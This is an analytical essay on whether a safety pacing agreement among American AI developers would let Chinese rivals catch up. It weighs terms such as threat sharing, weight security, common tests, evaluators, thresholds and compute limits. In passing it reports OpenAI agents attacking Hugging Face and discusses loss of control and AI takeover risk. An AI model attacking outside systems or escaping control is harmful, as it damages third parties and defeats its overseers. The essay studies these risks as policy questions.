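A lead of a few months matters in hacking because a model that finds software flaws can help an attacker almost immediately, and a few months' warning gives defenders time to repair them. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. It also expects governments to put some new military capabilities into use within weeks. The same lead probably matters much less for anything that depends on building large numbers of machines.

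According to scaling01, the length of software task a model can complete doubles about every four months. On that trend, a seven-month lead means the best American model can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as the best Chinese model can. If the lead falls to four months, the ratio falls to two. That would be a real loss of American advantage, though it might not change the outcome of any particular conflict.

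Several accounts of Chinese policy suggest that Beijing cares more about putting AI to use than about having the most advanced models. Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government, not to build artificial general intelligence. The USCC describes a similar strategy of winning through widespread adoption and constant improvement, without relying on a single breakthrough model. Astral Codex Ten argues that China has decided to accept models one or two years behind America's while putting them to use faster in robots, drones and missile targeting. If these accounts are right, losing three months of a seven-month lead would matter less to the balance of power than how well each country uses the models it has.

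The opposite view is strongest if AI soon does most of the work of building better AI. A small lead could then grow quickly, because the leading country would have better AI researchers to build its next systems, and the steady rates of progress in the equation would no longer hold. David Sacks, quoted by 80,000 Hours, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". But developers are also most likely to lose control of their systems when AI is doing most of this work. Bauschard accuses Amodei of inconsistency for fearing that advanced AI will escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government.

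A very large lead might be dangerous too. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that China might act against Taiwan or sabotage American AI if it believed American companies were close to a decisive advantage. Anthropic worries more about a close race, in which companies on both sides would test less and governments would hesitate to regulate. It wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly by restricting chips and distillation. That lead would let American developers fall a year behind their normal schedule without China overtaking them, even if Chinese developers never slowed down.

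## Which terms of an agreement expose signatories to foreign rivals

Few of the terms developers have discussed would delay them by anything like a year. Some require only staff time, and others would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones. One agreement can also combine a term that narrows the American lead with another that widens it, so anyone who objects that China would gain has to specify which term would cause this.

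### Sharing threat information

Developers that share threat information tell one another how attackers are getting at their models. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that Just Security cites, suggests that sharing account details, the networks that requests come from, patterns of use, and hashed prompts would help against distillation. A hashed prompt is a coded fingerprint that lets two companies check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text.

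This takes up some of each signatory's engineering time, and a signatory loses some revenue if it blocks honest customers by mistake. No signatory has to delay a model. Foreign distillers would be worse off, because a laboratory that loses its accounts with one American company can currently turn to another, as Moonshot reportedly did in the autumn. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, some Chinese resellers of Claude also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. A company that sees only its own traffic may mistake such a reseller for an ordinary customer.

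Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that distillation had helped shrink the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. If the Institute for Progress is right that distillation advances Chinese developers by 6.5 months, a joint defence that stopped a quarter of it would lengthen the lead by about 1.6 months. That gain might not last, since even Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

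### Securing model weights

Under a common security standard, each signatory would limit who can copy its model weights, watch for intruders and let someone check the results. This can take a lot of work. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI, though the count doesn't show how serious they were. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company had two reasons for the delay, better security for the weights and better alignment. Alignment means that the model reliably does what its developers intend.

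Terms that require better security give foreign rivals no advantage. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warns that American companies are far from being able to keep out a hostile government. If so, China might soon steal a superhuman model from a company that raced to build it, and a slower company with better security could end up further ahead.

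If the security work delays the model, that argument holds only if the risk of theft is high. Suppose a theft would erase a seven-month lead, and a six-week delay would halve the chance of theft. If Chinese developers keep their normal speed, the delay increases the expected lead only if the chance of theft was originally above about one in three. But companies can do much of the security work while training their next model, and then it doesn't shorten the lead.

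### What common tests cost

Signatories to a common testing agreement would run the same tests before release and compare or publish the results. How much this delays a release depends on how much testing they already do. A 30-day test would add no delay for a company that already gives the government 30 days with each new model, as the recent executive order asks. Officials had reportedly considered asking for 90 days.

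The best-known estimate of the money involved comes from Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. He considered the main American safety bills of 2025, which would require the largest companies to:

- publish the rules their models follow and a safety policy;
- protect whistleblowers;
- test whether their models could help cause mass casualties;
- report dangerous results to the government.

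He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a company that paid higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most a thousandth to that cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of about 1 per cent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 per cent for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

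On these figures, an American developer that could have trained a model ten times as big as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as big. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one or two years. A 2 per cent rise in costs would therefore set American developers back by three to six days.

Several of Alexander's assumptions are generous. If a training run costs $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, the same $25 million is 1 per cent of it before counting any delay. Anthropic's contract with Accenture costs eight times as much per year as his testing budget. The 1 per cent figure also comes from private conversations. Alexander acknowledges he could be wrong by a factor of ten, but a 10 per cent rise in costs would still mean a setback of only two to four weeks. The estimate is fairly convincing for tests and disclosure, but it doesn't apply to a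 release hold or a limit on research, because neither works mainly by raising the cost of a training run.

Staff time may be the larger expense. Rojas reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from capability work to alignment and other safety work. If each costs the company $1 million a year, an invented but plausible figure, 100 of them cost $100 million a year, four times Alexander's testing budget. The capability work they no longer do probably matters more than their salaries.

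Foreign companies would gain very few customers if signatories used shared safety tests. If the questions leaked, however, a foreign developer could train its model to pass them. When the agreement ends, signatories can immediately reassign the staff who worked on the tests, and they have little else to recover.

### Incident reports

Under an incident-reporting term, a signatory that had an accident would tell the others what happened and what stopped it. Reporting takes some staff and lawyers' time and can be embarrassing, but an incident sets a developer back much more. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and slowed its other development, according to Holland & Knight. If a quick warning spared another developer a similar pause, the term would save time overall.

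A useful report also reveals secrets. Holland & Knight mention that about 95 per cent of the agents in the July attack were running an internal research model. A competitor that learned this on the first day would know that OpenAI had such a model and something about what it could do. Foreign rivals could steal reports more easily if they passed among several companies than if they stayed in one. But the signatories should want Chinese developers to learn how to avoid the same accident. They could send the full report to a neutral body and circulate only the lessons.

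### Embedded outside evaluators

Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows what this term involves. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly object to them. Other evaluators have narrower arrangements. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one part of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

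Six evaluators cost little for a company of Anthropic's size, but they may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says the six will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Even 100 evaluators at $500,000 each would cost only $50 million a year, and development could continue while they worked.

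Leaks are the main way an agreement could help foreign rivals. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from its independent evaluators because they may also work for other companies. METR's team may not share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. These restrictions also protect Anthropic from foreign spies, but they may make the evaluations less informative. A person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can be relevant to judging a model's risks.

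Evaluators also make the more demanding terms safer to accept. A signatory that has agreed to limit its research can't see whether its competitors are doing the same, but an evaluator inside each company can. Evaluators can't see what Chinese developers are doing unless those developers let them in.

### Common safety thresholds

A common safety threshold puts signatories at almost no disadvantage to foreign rivals until a signatory has a model dangerous enough to reach it. After that, the disadvantage depends on how long the safeguards take, which nobody can know in advance.

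Exposure also depends on what has to stop. A ban on selling the model works like a release hold, while a ban on further training or internal use works like a pause. The version Amodei wants Congress to pass would let regulators block either training or deployment, though Diario TI notes that he proposes no actual values. A Chinese developer seven months behind would catch up in about seven months if it kept its normal speed, so the signatories would have roughly that long to finish their safeguards before it passed them.

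AI Futures Project would eventually have agreements limit risk directly. In its illustrative example, outside assessors allow each of three companies an average risk of about 1 per cent a month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. The group likes this approach because companies could reduce their risk in ways other than slowing down, such as agreeing to use safer methods that need ten times as much computing power. But by the Institute for Progress's figures, a tenfold loss of efficiency would use up nearly 11 of the 13 months of lead that America gets from its computing advantage.

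Some critics want a permanent limit. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. If only American companies obeyed such a ban, they could never make up their losses to foreign rivals. Signatories to an ordinary threshold can resume development as soon as their safeguards are good enough, and how much they can recover depends mostly on how long the pause lasts.

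### Release holds

A signatory loses sales during a release hold because it cannot yet offer a model it has already paid for. Of all the terms, this one gives outsiders the most immediate commercial opening, because customers notice a missing product before they notice slower research. Most of the lost revenue would probably not go to Chinese developers. Customers who had kept an older American model could upgrade on the day the hold ended, but those who had rebuilt their products around a Chinese model might not return.

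A hold can hurt Chinese developers by giving them less to copy. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, which Moonshot denies. If he is right, even a tightly restricted model was useful to a follower soon after its release.

The signatories could reduce their losses by selling to trusted partners first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and as OpenAI did, at the government's request, with GPT-5.6. The partners' payments would make up for some of the lost sales. According to Just Security, Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress is studying whether such releases could partly rebuild the American lead.

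Anthropic's pause on general releases has no end date. According to Freedom Bunker, it will last until the company is better at flagging misuse. Such a condition makes more sense for safety than a fixed date, but customers who can't tell when the next model will arrive have more reason to look elsewhere.

### Limits on training compute

Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", and Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI. Signatories that agree to limit training compute therefore give up some of the advantage that Chinese developers find hardest to match.

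A company can still use the idle chips to serve customers, so it need not lose much revenue. AI Futures Project suggests that developers spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. The companies could sell more access to their existing models, perhaps at lower prices. Chinese competitors might lose customers at first, but they would gain some later if American models improved too slowly.

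AI Futures Project's proposal would also help foreign rivals by making companies publish most of the code and results from the computing they assign to safety research. The proposal requires this because regulators can't easily tell safety research from capability research. A company would gain little by presenting capability research as safety research if all its competitors, including Chinese ones, could read it. The group accepts that the United States should not unilaterally publish all its AI research, and it would let companies withhold some code, such as anything that reveals a model's architecture.

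AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped improving their models altogether. It puts the current lead at four to eight months, which implies that Chinese developers would progress at between a third and two-thirds of their normal speed during the halt. The evidence from Z.ai and Moonshot can't support a slowdown that large, but a complete halt would leave followers with much less to copy than pacing would.

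When a training limit ends, the companies still have their chips and can quickly recover some of what they lost. They might also have used the time to prepare data for the next training run. But a sudden burst of training would partly defeat the limit's purpose. AI Futures Project similarly warns that after an international agreement ends, large amounts of unused computing power could produce very fast progress.

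### Limits on using AI to do AI research

An agreement could require a company to wait before using a new model to help build later ones. Anthropic's own rule sets the wait at 14 days, Amodei's proposed law would set it at 60 to 90 days, and AI Futures Project suggests nine months. All three rules let the company sell the model during the wait.

If Chinese developers finish comparable models about nine months later, American researchers with a 90-day wait would still be using AI about six months more advanced than the best Chinese models. With a nine-month wait, the two sides would be using roughly equal models, and the Americans would have to rely on their other advantages, mainly computing power.

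However, Chinese researchers can get Claude through a reseller instead of using Chinese models. A laboratory in Beijing could start using a new Anthropic model for AI research on the day it was released, while Anthropic's own staff would have to wait up to nine months. This is a strong reason to combine a long wait with joint action against resellers and distillers, or with a limited release.

If a rule kept researchers from using the newest model, much of the lost progress would be in ordinary engineering. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and an older model would presumably write it more slowly or with more mistakes. AI Futures Project expects the rule to slow progress most where AI would otherwise improve itself quickly, which is also where a small lead matters most. Researchers could use the newest model as soon as the rule ended, but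 they would not get back the work it might have done in the meantime.

Compliance with a limit on AI models doing AI research is hard to check. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* contrasts such a limit with the nuclear arms treaties of the 1970s, which capped missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks just like one where a model is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside an American company could look at what its models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research, but nobody could do the same in China without Beijing's permission.

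### A 30-day test and a 25 per cent cut in training

Two possible agreements show how much the effects of these terms can differ. In the first, the four leading American developers put every new frontier model through a common 30-day test before release, in addition to the tests they already run. In the second, they cut their training compute by 25 per cent for a year. Both examples assume that the developers sell $100 billion of AI services a year, that their next generation of models would add $10 billion a year, and that Chinese developers would gain at most 8 per cent of any sales the Americans lose.

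At Alexander's prices, the tests cost the four companies about $100 million a year in total. Releasing the new models 30 days late also costs them about $0.8 billion in sales, of which at most $66 million goes to Chinese developers. The companies can keep using their new models internally throughout the test.

The training cut delays the new models by about six weeks, based on the Institute for Progress's relationship between computing power and progress. The companies lose about $1.1 billion in sales, of which at most $90 million goes to Chinese developers. But if they had been spending 60 per cent of their computing power on training and 40 per cent on customers, they can serve 37.5 per cent more customers after the cut. Selling 3 per cent of the extra capacity at current prices would make up for the lost sales.

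The table shows the effect on the American lead, with each range running from the worse case for the United States to the better one. In the worse case, Chinese developers keep their normal speed. In the better case, the 30-day test delays them by the full month, and the training cut makes them lose three-fifths as much time as the Americans do, in line with the earlier guess about pacing.

| | Today | With the 30-day test | With the training cut |
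|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in finished models (months) | 9 | 9–10 | 7.7–8.5 |
| Lead in released models (months) | 7 | 6–7 | 5.7–6.5 |

The test leaves the true lead intact or slightly longer, while the training cut shortens it by two to six weeks. That loss is small because progress responds weakly to computing power, but for the same reason the cut does little to delay dangerous capabilities. To delay them by a whole year this way, American developers would have to give up about 92 per cent of their training compute and would lose almost all of their advantage over China. This supports Amodei's preference for thresholds over limits on computing power.

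### Foreign exposure and antitrust risk

The next table ranks the terms by how much foreign rivals could gain and by how much antitrust risk the signatories would take, with 1 as the highest. The ranks are judgments about a typical version of each term, and a very long or very short version could rank differently. Selling to trusted partners first has its own row because it differs so much from an ordinary hold.

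| Term | Foreign exposure | Antitrust risk | What outsiders could gain | Can signatories recover the loss afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on using AI for AI research | 1 | 3 | Capability, if the wait is long | Partly |
| Limits on training compute | 2 | 2 | Capability | Mostly |
| Common safety thresholds | 3 | 5 | Customers, and capability if training stops | Depends on how long the stop lasts |
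| Release holds | 4 | 1 | Customers | Mostly, except customers who have rebuilt on other models |
| Common tests | 5 | 7 | A few days' progress, and test questions if they leak | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | 6 | 10 | Secrets, if they leak | Not leaked secrets |
| Incident reports | 7 | 6 | Secrets, if they leak | Not leaked secrets |
| Release to trusted partners first | 8 | 4 | Some customers, but fewer outputs to distil | Mostly |
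| Sharing threat information | 9 | 8 | Nothing, and distillers lose access | Little to recover |
| Securing model weights | 10 | 9 | Nothing, and thieves lose opportunities | Little to recover |

The rankings of terms by exposure to foreign rivals and by antitrust risk broadly agree. The four terms with the greatest exposure include the three with the greatest antitrust risk, because a promise to build or sell less can both harm customers and help rivals outside the agreement.

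Release holds carry more antitrust risk than their exposure to foreign rivals would suggest. A hold immediately deprives customers of a product, which is a harm under antitrust law. It may also deprive Chinese developers of a new model to copy, but it still restricts output. The gap between legal risk and foreign exposure is wider when developers agree to release a model only to trusted partners, because they withhold it from most of the market partly to keep it from Chinese laboratories.

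Embedded evaluators are an exception in the other direction. Each developer can invite them in without consulting a competitor, as Anthropic did, so there may be no agreement for a court to examine, but every additional person with access could leak information. Publishing safety research, which the table leaves out, is similar. A company can do it alone with little antitrust risk, but Chinese developers can read the results as soon as they are published.

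## Conditions that limit the foreign gain, and bringing foreign firms in

Signatories that want a riskier term can decide in advance how much ground they are willing to lose to outsiders. They could cap the slowdown at the size of their current lead, release everyone from the agreement if a Chinese developer came too close, or commit for only a few months at a time. They could also refuse to start until enough companies had joined.

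### Amodei's conditions

In Bauschard's summary, Amodei thinks democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei argues that if Chinese developers got ahead, they would run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, China could then "militarily dominate democracies".

Amodei pairs this cap with measures to keep China behind. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants Washington to stop China from buying powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, to do more against smugglers, and to limit how far Chinese companies can use foreign data centres remotely. He also wants action against unauthorised distillation and better protection for model weights.

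Amodei is just as cautious about a deal with Beijing. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that he fears democracies might cut back sharply because they believe China will do the same, and that China might then stop complying. By then AI might be powerful enough to make China geopolitically dominant. He therefore insists on strict verification and, in the near term, on preserving the lead of the United States and its allies, according to 凤凰网. In the long run he wants every country to observe a common speed limit, though he told CBS he didn't know whether that was possible. In November he restated the third step of his plan as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

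Two of these aims pull against each other. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes Amodei asking for a lead "as large as possible", but a country that slows down by the amount of its lead uses the lead up. The aims fit together only if chip controls and action against distillation first make the lead longer. Taken literally, his cap would also let China draw level, so a practical version needs a minimum lead that the signatories will not give up:

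permitted delay = current lead − minimum lead + time Chinese developers lose

If American developers had a seven-month lead and needed to keep at least three months of it, they could fall four months behind their normal schedule. If Chinese developers ran at 0.85 of their usual pace for a year, they would lose 1.8 months, and the permitted American delay would rise to 5.8 months. Chip controls that added two months to the lead would raise the permitted delay to 7.8 months, still well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

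The signatories don't control export policy either. Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, although Beijing has avoided them to develop its own industry. NDTV reports that by mid-September his administration had not sanctioned the Chinese companies it accused of distillation. If Washington allowed more chip sales, that could shorten the lead and force the developers to speed up.

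### Measuring the lead

This year's estimates of the lead range from four months to about nine. A minimum lead of three months would therefore leave room for a delay of one month on the lowest estimate and about six on the highest. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Qi cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. Models with similar scores can still be several months apart, but a company that wanted to leave an agreement would quote the 2.7 per cent figure because it sounds smaller.

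Each possible judge has a drawback. The signatories know what their unreleased models can do, but they have a commercial interest in the answer. Epoch AI has no model to sell, but it sees mostly public ones. CAISI, the American government institute, could test unreleased American models alongside released Chinese ones, but it answers to an administration that opposes a slowdown. The agreement could use the median of several evaluators' estimates, so that no single evaluator could end the agreement.

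The measurement will also come late, because evaluators can test a Chinese model only after its developer releases it. With about six months between Moonshot's major releases and another month for testing, the signatories may be acting on information that is seven months old, while the lead has continued to shrink. They would need to stop slowing down before they reached their minimum:

stopping point = minimum lead + (*f* − *s*) × delay in measurement

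As before, *s* and *f* are the leaders' and followers' shares of their normal pace. If the leaders run at three-quarters pace (*s* = 0.75) and the followers at full pace (*f* = 1), a seven-month delay adds 1.75 months to the stopping point, so signatories that want to keep a three-month lead should stop slowing down when their lead falls to 4.75 months. In a complete halt (*s* = 0), the same delay adds seven months and raises the stopping point to ten. That is longer than the present lead, so a halt could never begin under this rule, although mild pacing could.

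### Escape clauses

An escape clause releases the signatories if an outsider comes within a stated distance of them. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had a similar clause. Britain, the United States and Japan limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. The treaty therefore let any of the three countries build more if an outsider's new ships threatened its security. That country had to tell the other two how much it would build and why, and they could then expand in proportion.

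A second treaty followed in 1936, without Japan. Two years later Britain, the United States and France used a clause in it to raise the limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, because Japan had refused to say what it was building. As they suspected, Japan was building larger ships, of more than 60,000 tons. AI developers could face the same problem of secrecy if more Chinese companies kept their best models private.

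Chinese developers might have a reason to hide their progress. If an American slowdown helped them catch up, they would not want to end it by releasing a model that came too close to American ones. But they also need customers and investors, who want to see strong models.

The clause could also release signatories too early. In January 2025, a clause that let each signatory compare itself with DeepSeek would have freed Google and Anthropic from the agreement because R1 had overtaken them, even though OpenAI was still ahead. The agreement should instead measure how far foreign developers are behind the best signatory, and it should ignore developers' own scores. If the clause had taken effect when the gap fell to four months, the agreement would have ended under DeepSeek's figures for V4 Pro but stayed in force under CAISI's.

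Even honest evaluators will sometimes be wrong. Suppose an evaluator tests the lead every quarter and wrongly reports a breach one time in ten. The chance of at least one false alarm in two years is 57 per cent. If two of three evaluators had to agree, the chance would fall to about 20 per cent, assuming their errors were independent. The errors would not be fully independent, because all three evaluators would test the same released models.

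OpenAI's policy already lets it loosen safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without them. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, sees this clause as a sign that companies have built the race into their own rules. A shared agreement could limit the effect of such a clause by relaxing in steps. For example, a 90-day wait before using a new model for research could fall to 60 days and then to 30 as the lead over foreign rivals shrank. A mistaken measurement of that lead would then shorten the wait by a month rather than end the agreement.

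### Short terms and minimum membership

Giving an agreement a short term limits how much of their lead American developers can lose, without requiring anyone to prove that China has caught up. If they work at three-quarters pace for six months, they lose at most a month and a half. The agreement then ends unless the signatories agree to renew it. Anthropic has done something similar on its own. Freedom Bunker reports that it delayed pre-training until January and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. A qualified agency could also extend the waiting period that Amodei wants written into law.

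A six-month agreement may be too short for alignment research, and companies that expect it to end soon can spend the time preparing a burst of training. Short terms suit the early stages of an agreement better, when nobody knows how Chinese developers will respond.

The signatories could also make the terms depend on who has joined. If nothing started until the leading Chinese developers joined, each of them would have a veto, as with any minimum participation clause. A two-stage agreement would avoid this. Common tests and security standards could start when the four leading American developers signed, and limits on training compute could start only once the main Chinese developers had also signed. The first stage would give foreign rivals very little, so the American developers could begin it alone.

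### Whether chip controls put China off

Chinese commentators treated the conditions as the real purpose of Amodei's plan. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) quotes a *Global Times* editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *Anthropic CEO呼籲控制AI發展速度 官媒：實質是對華「冷戰劇本」*, in the Hong Kong newspaper am730, reports the *Global Times*'s more specific complaint that the United States would first widen the technical gap by cutting off chips and distillation, and then offer China a joint slowdown with conditions attached. That fairly describes how the plan would look from Beijing. The editorial added that shutting out Chinese companies would make a loss of control more likely.

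Experts interviewed by the *Global Times* agreed. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade academy, thought Americans assume that other countries will do to them what they would do to others, and warned that this was splitting the AI supply chain. A state newspaper chose to print these opinions, so they are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese developers might accept in private.

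Chinese officials do worry about AI, though often about how foreigners might use it. Chen Yixin, a senior security official, warned the day after Amodei's essay appeared that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system and critical infrastructure, according to The Korea Times. He also accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. Someone with these fears could easily conclude that China should develop AI faster.

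The American argument is that pressure makes China more willing to negotiate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks stronger export controls and more action against smuggling would improve the American position if the United States wanted a treaty. But controls are useful in bargaining only if the United States would ease them in exchange for something, and Amodei wants to keep them in place during the talks. Under his approach, the controls can still gain time, but they give China no reason to sign a treaty.

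They could also provoke retaliation. China restricts exports of the rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that the American AI boom depends on many data centre components from China. If Beijing withheld those components, American developers would slow down even without an agreement to do so, and they would get none of the safety benefits of an agreed slowdown.

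The two governments agreed in September to talk about AI despite existing controls. This is weak evidence that they would agree to anything beyond talks, because an agreement to talk requires neither side to give anything up.

### Other American designs

ChinaTalk credits three sources with working out how the United States might pace its developers: the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, and Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought. It adds that nobody had combined such designs with the evidence on distillation to ask what would then happen to Chinese AI, which is the question that matters most to the objection.

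The AI Futures Project assumes, in effect, that Chinese developers would slow down a great deal if American progress stopped. If they slowed only a little, its strictest limits would have to end months earlier than planned.

In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), an interview with his colleague Scott Singer, Leicht lays out a sequence of steps in which China comes last. The industry must first agree on what pacing means, for instance limits on capability or on the use of computing power, and then settle who checks compliance. The government would remove legal barriers, write the agreed standard into law so that nobody could defect, and eventually take it abroad. This sequence assumes that the American lead will last through the domestic stages, which could take a long time, since Leicht doubts that Congress will act soon enough. He also thinks that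 a single major developer outside the agreement would leave almost as much risk as before. He was talking about the industry in general, but the point would apply to DeepSeek or Moonshot once they were close to the frontier.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, recommends preparing to pace AI development but not starting yet. It proposes thresholds for when automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. If developers crossed one, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. The researchers assume that China will keep competing, so they want the United States to extend its lead in the meantime to gain time and bargaining power. They reject any measure that would systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, and they aren't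 sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* describes a pause that the United States and China would both join from the start. They would agree on a red line that triggers the pause and green lines that end it, and each would monitor the other's data centres. People in both countries could keep using existing models. The supporter in this imagined debate expects China to have the stronger reason to agree because it is losing the race. That is plausible, but pausing both sides would also preserve the American lead, and Beijing may prefer to keep learning from American models until it catches up.

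### What Chinese companies have promised

Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer now called Z.ai, has already accepted something close to a safety threshold. It was the only company from mainland China among the sixteen that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI also signed. The companies promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also promised to test for serious threats, protect unreleased model weights and work toward sharing information.

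The commitments are voluntary, and the signatories were to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Z.ai did not meet that deadline. METR surveyed published frameworks in December 2025 and found twelve, none from a Chinese company. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can already build working attacks on a web browser, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether releasing such a model broke the company's promise.

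In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models for serious risks, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety measures and support research on frontier risks. Much of this resembles what Western companies had promised, but the Chinese text does not commit anyone to stop at a threshold. The idea of such thresholds is still familiar in China. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a framework with red lines for dangerous capabilities.

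These documents suggest that Chinese developers might join an agreement on testing or security, but they contain no evidence that any Chinese company would accept a slower pace.

### The dialogue between the governments

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced little until that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

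Before the new round of talks in September 2026, the Center for American Progress urged the American and Chinese governments to share their worries about losing control of AI models and to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had put staying ahead of China first, was to lead the American delegation. After Trump and Xi met later that month, Axios reported that the two countries had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The American government called it a dialogue on super intelligence, while the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue in its statement.

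The channel could help with accidents that cross borders. If a swarm of American agents attacked computers in China, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating it as an attack by the American government. But the channel does not limit what companies in either country may build. When Amodei welcomed the agreement at the end of November, he mentioned the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation, but still listed safety coordination as something for the United States to pursue.

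Singer thinks Beijing's refusal to slow down reflects current geopolitics and may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. An incident channel could speed up that change if American reports persuaded Chinese officials that the danger was real, but the officials might instead see the reports as more fearmongering.

### Checking compliance

The table compares the terms of a safety agreement with what Chinese companies promised in Seoul or in their own industry's commitments, and gives the main way to check each term from outside.

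| Term | Promised by Chinese companies | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Common tests | Testing, but by their own methods | Run the tests on released models |
| Securing model weights | Z.ai specifically, others in general terms | Inspection |
| Sharing information on risks | Z.ai, as an aim | Compare reports with known incidents |
| Safety thresholds | Z.ai only | Test released models; unreleased ones need access |
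| Embedded evaluators | No | Beijing would have to admit them |
| Fixed release holds | No | Release dates are public, completion dates are not |
| Limits on training compute | No | Estimates from chip supplies and electricity use, or inspection |
| Limits on using AI for AI research | No | Inspection inside the company |

Part of checking whether foreign firms comply is easy when their models are open-weight. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and test it, so a Chinese developer that agreed not to release models above a threshold could not break its promise in secret. The Chinese government could also enforce such a rule by adding tests for biological or cyber weapons to the security assessment it already requires for public chatbots.

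What happens before release is much harder to see. The owners of overseas data centres could report how much computing power their Chinese customers use, but monitoring data centres inside China would require inspectors or equipment on site. Beijing would want the same access in return, and American companies that already worry about the theft of their model weights would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors in.

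Fist and colleagues therefore want the government to speed up work on verification technology that rivals can use without trusting each other. Ideally, it would confirm how much computing power a training run had used without revealing anything about the model. Leicht and Singer say the science is at an early stage and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible. For now, the United States could check with some confidence whether China was keeping a promise about released models, but it would mostly have to trust a Chinese promise to slow down.
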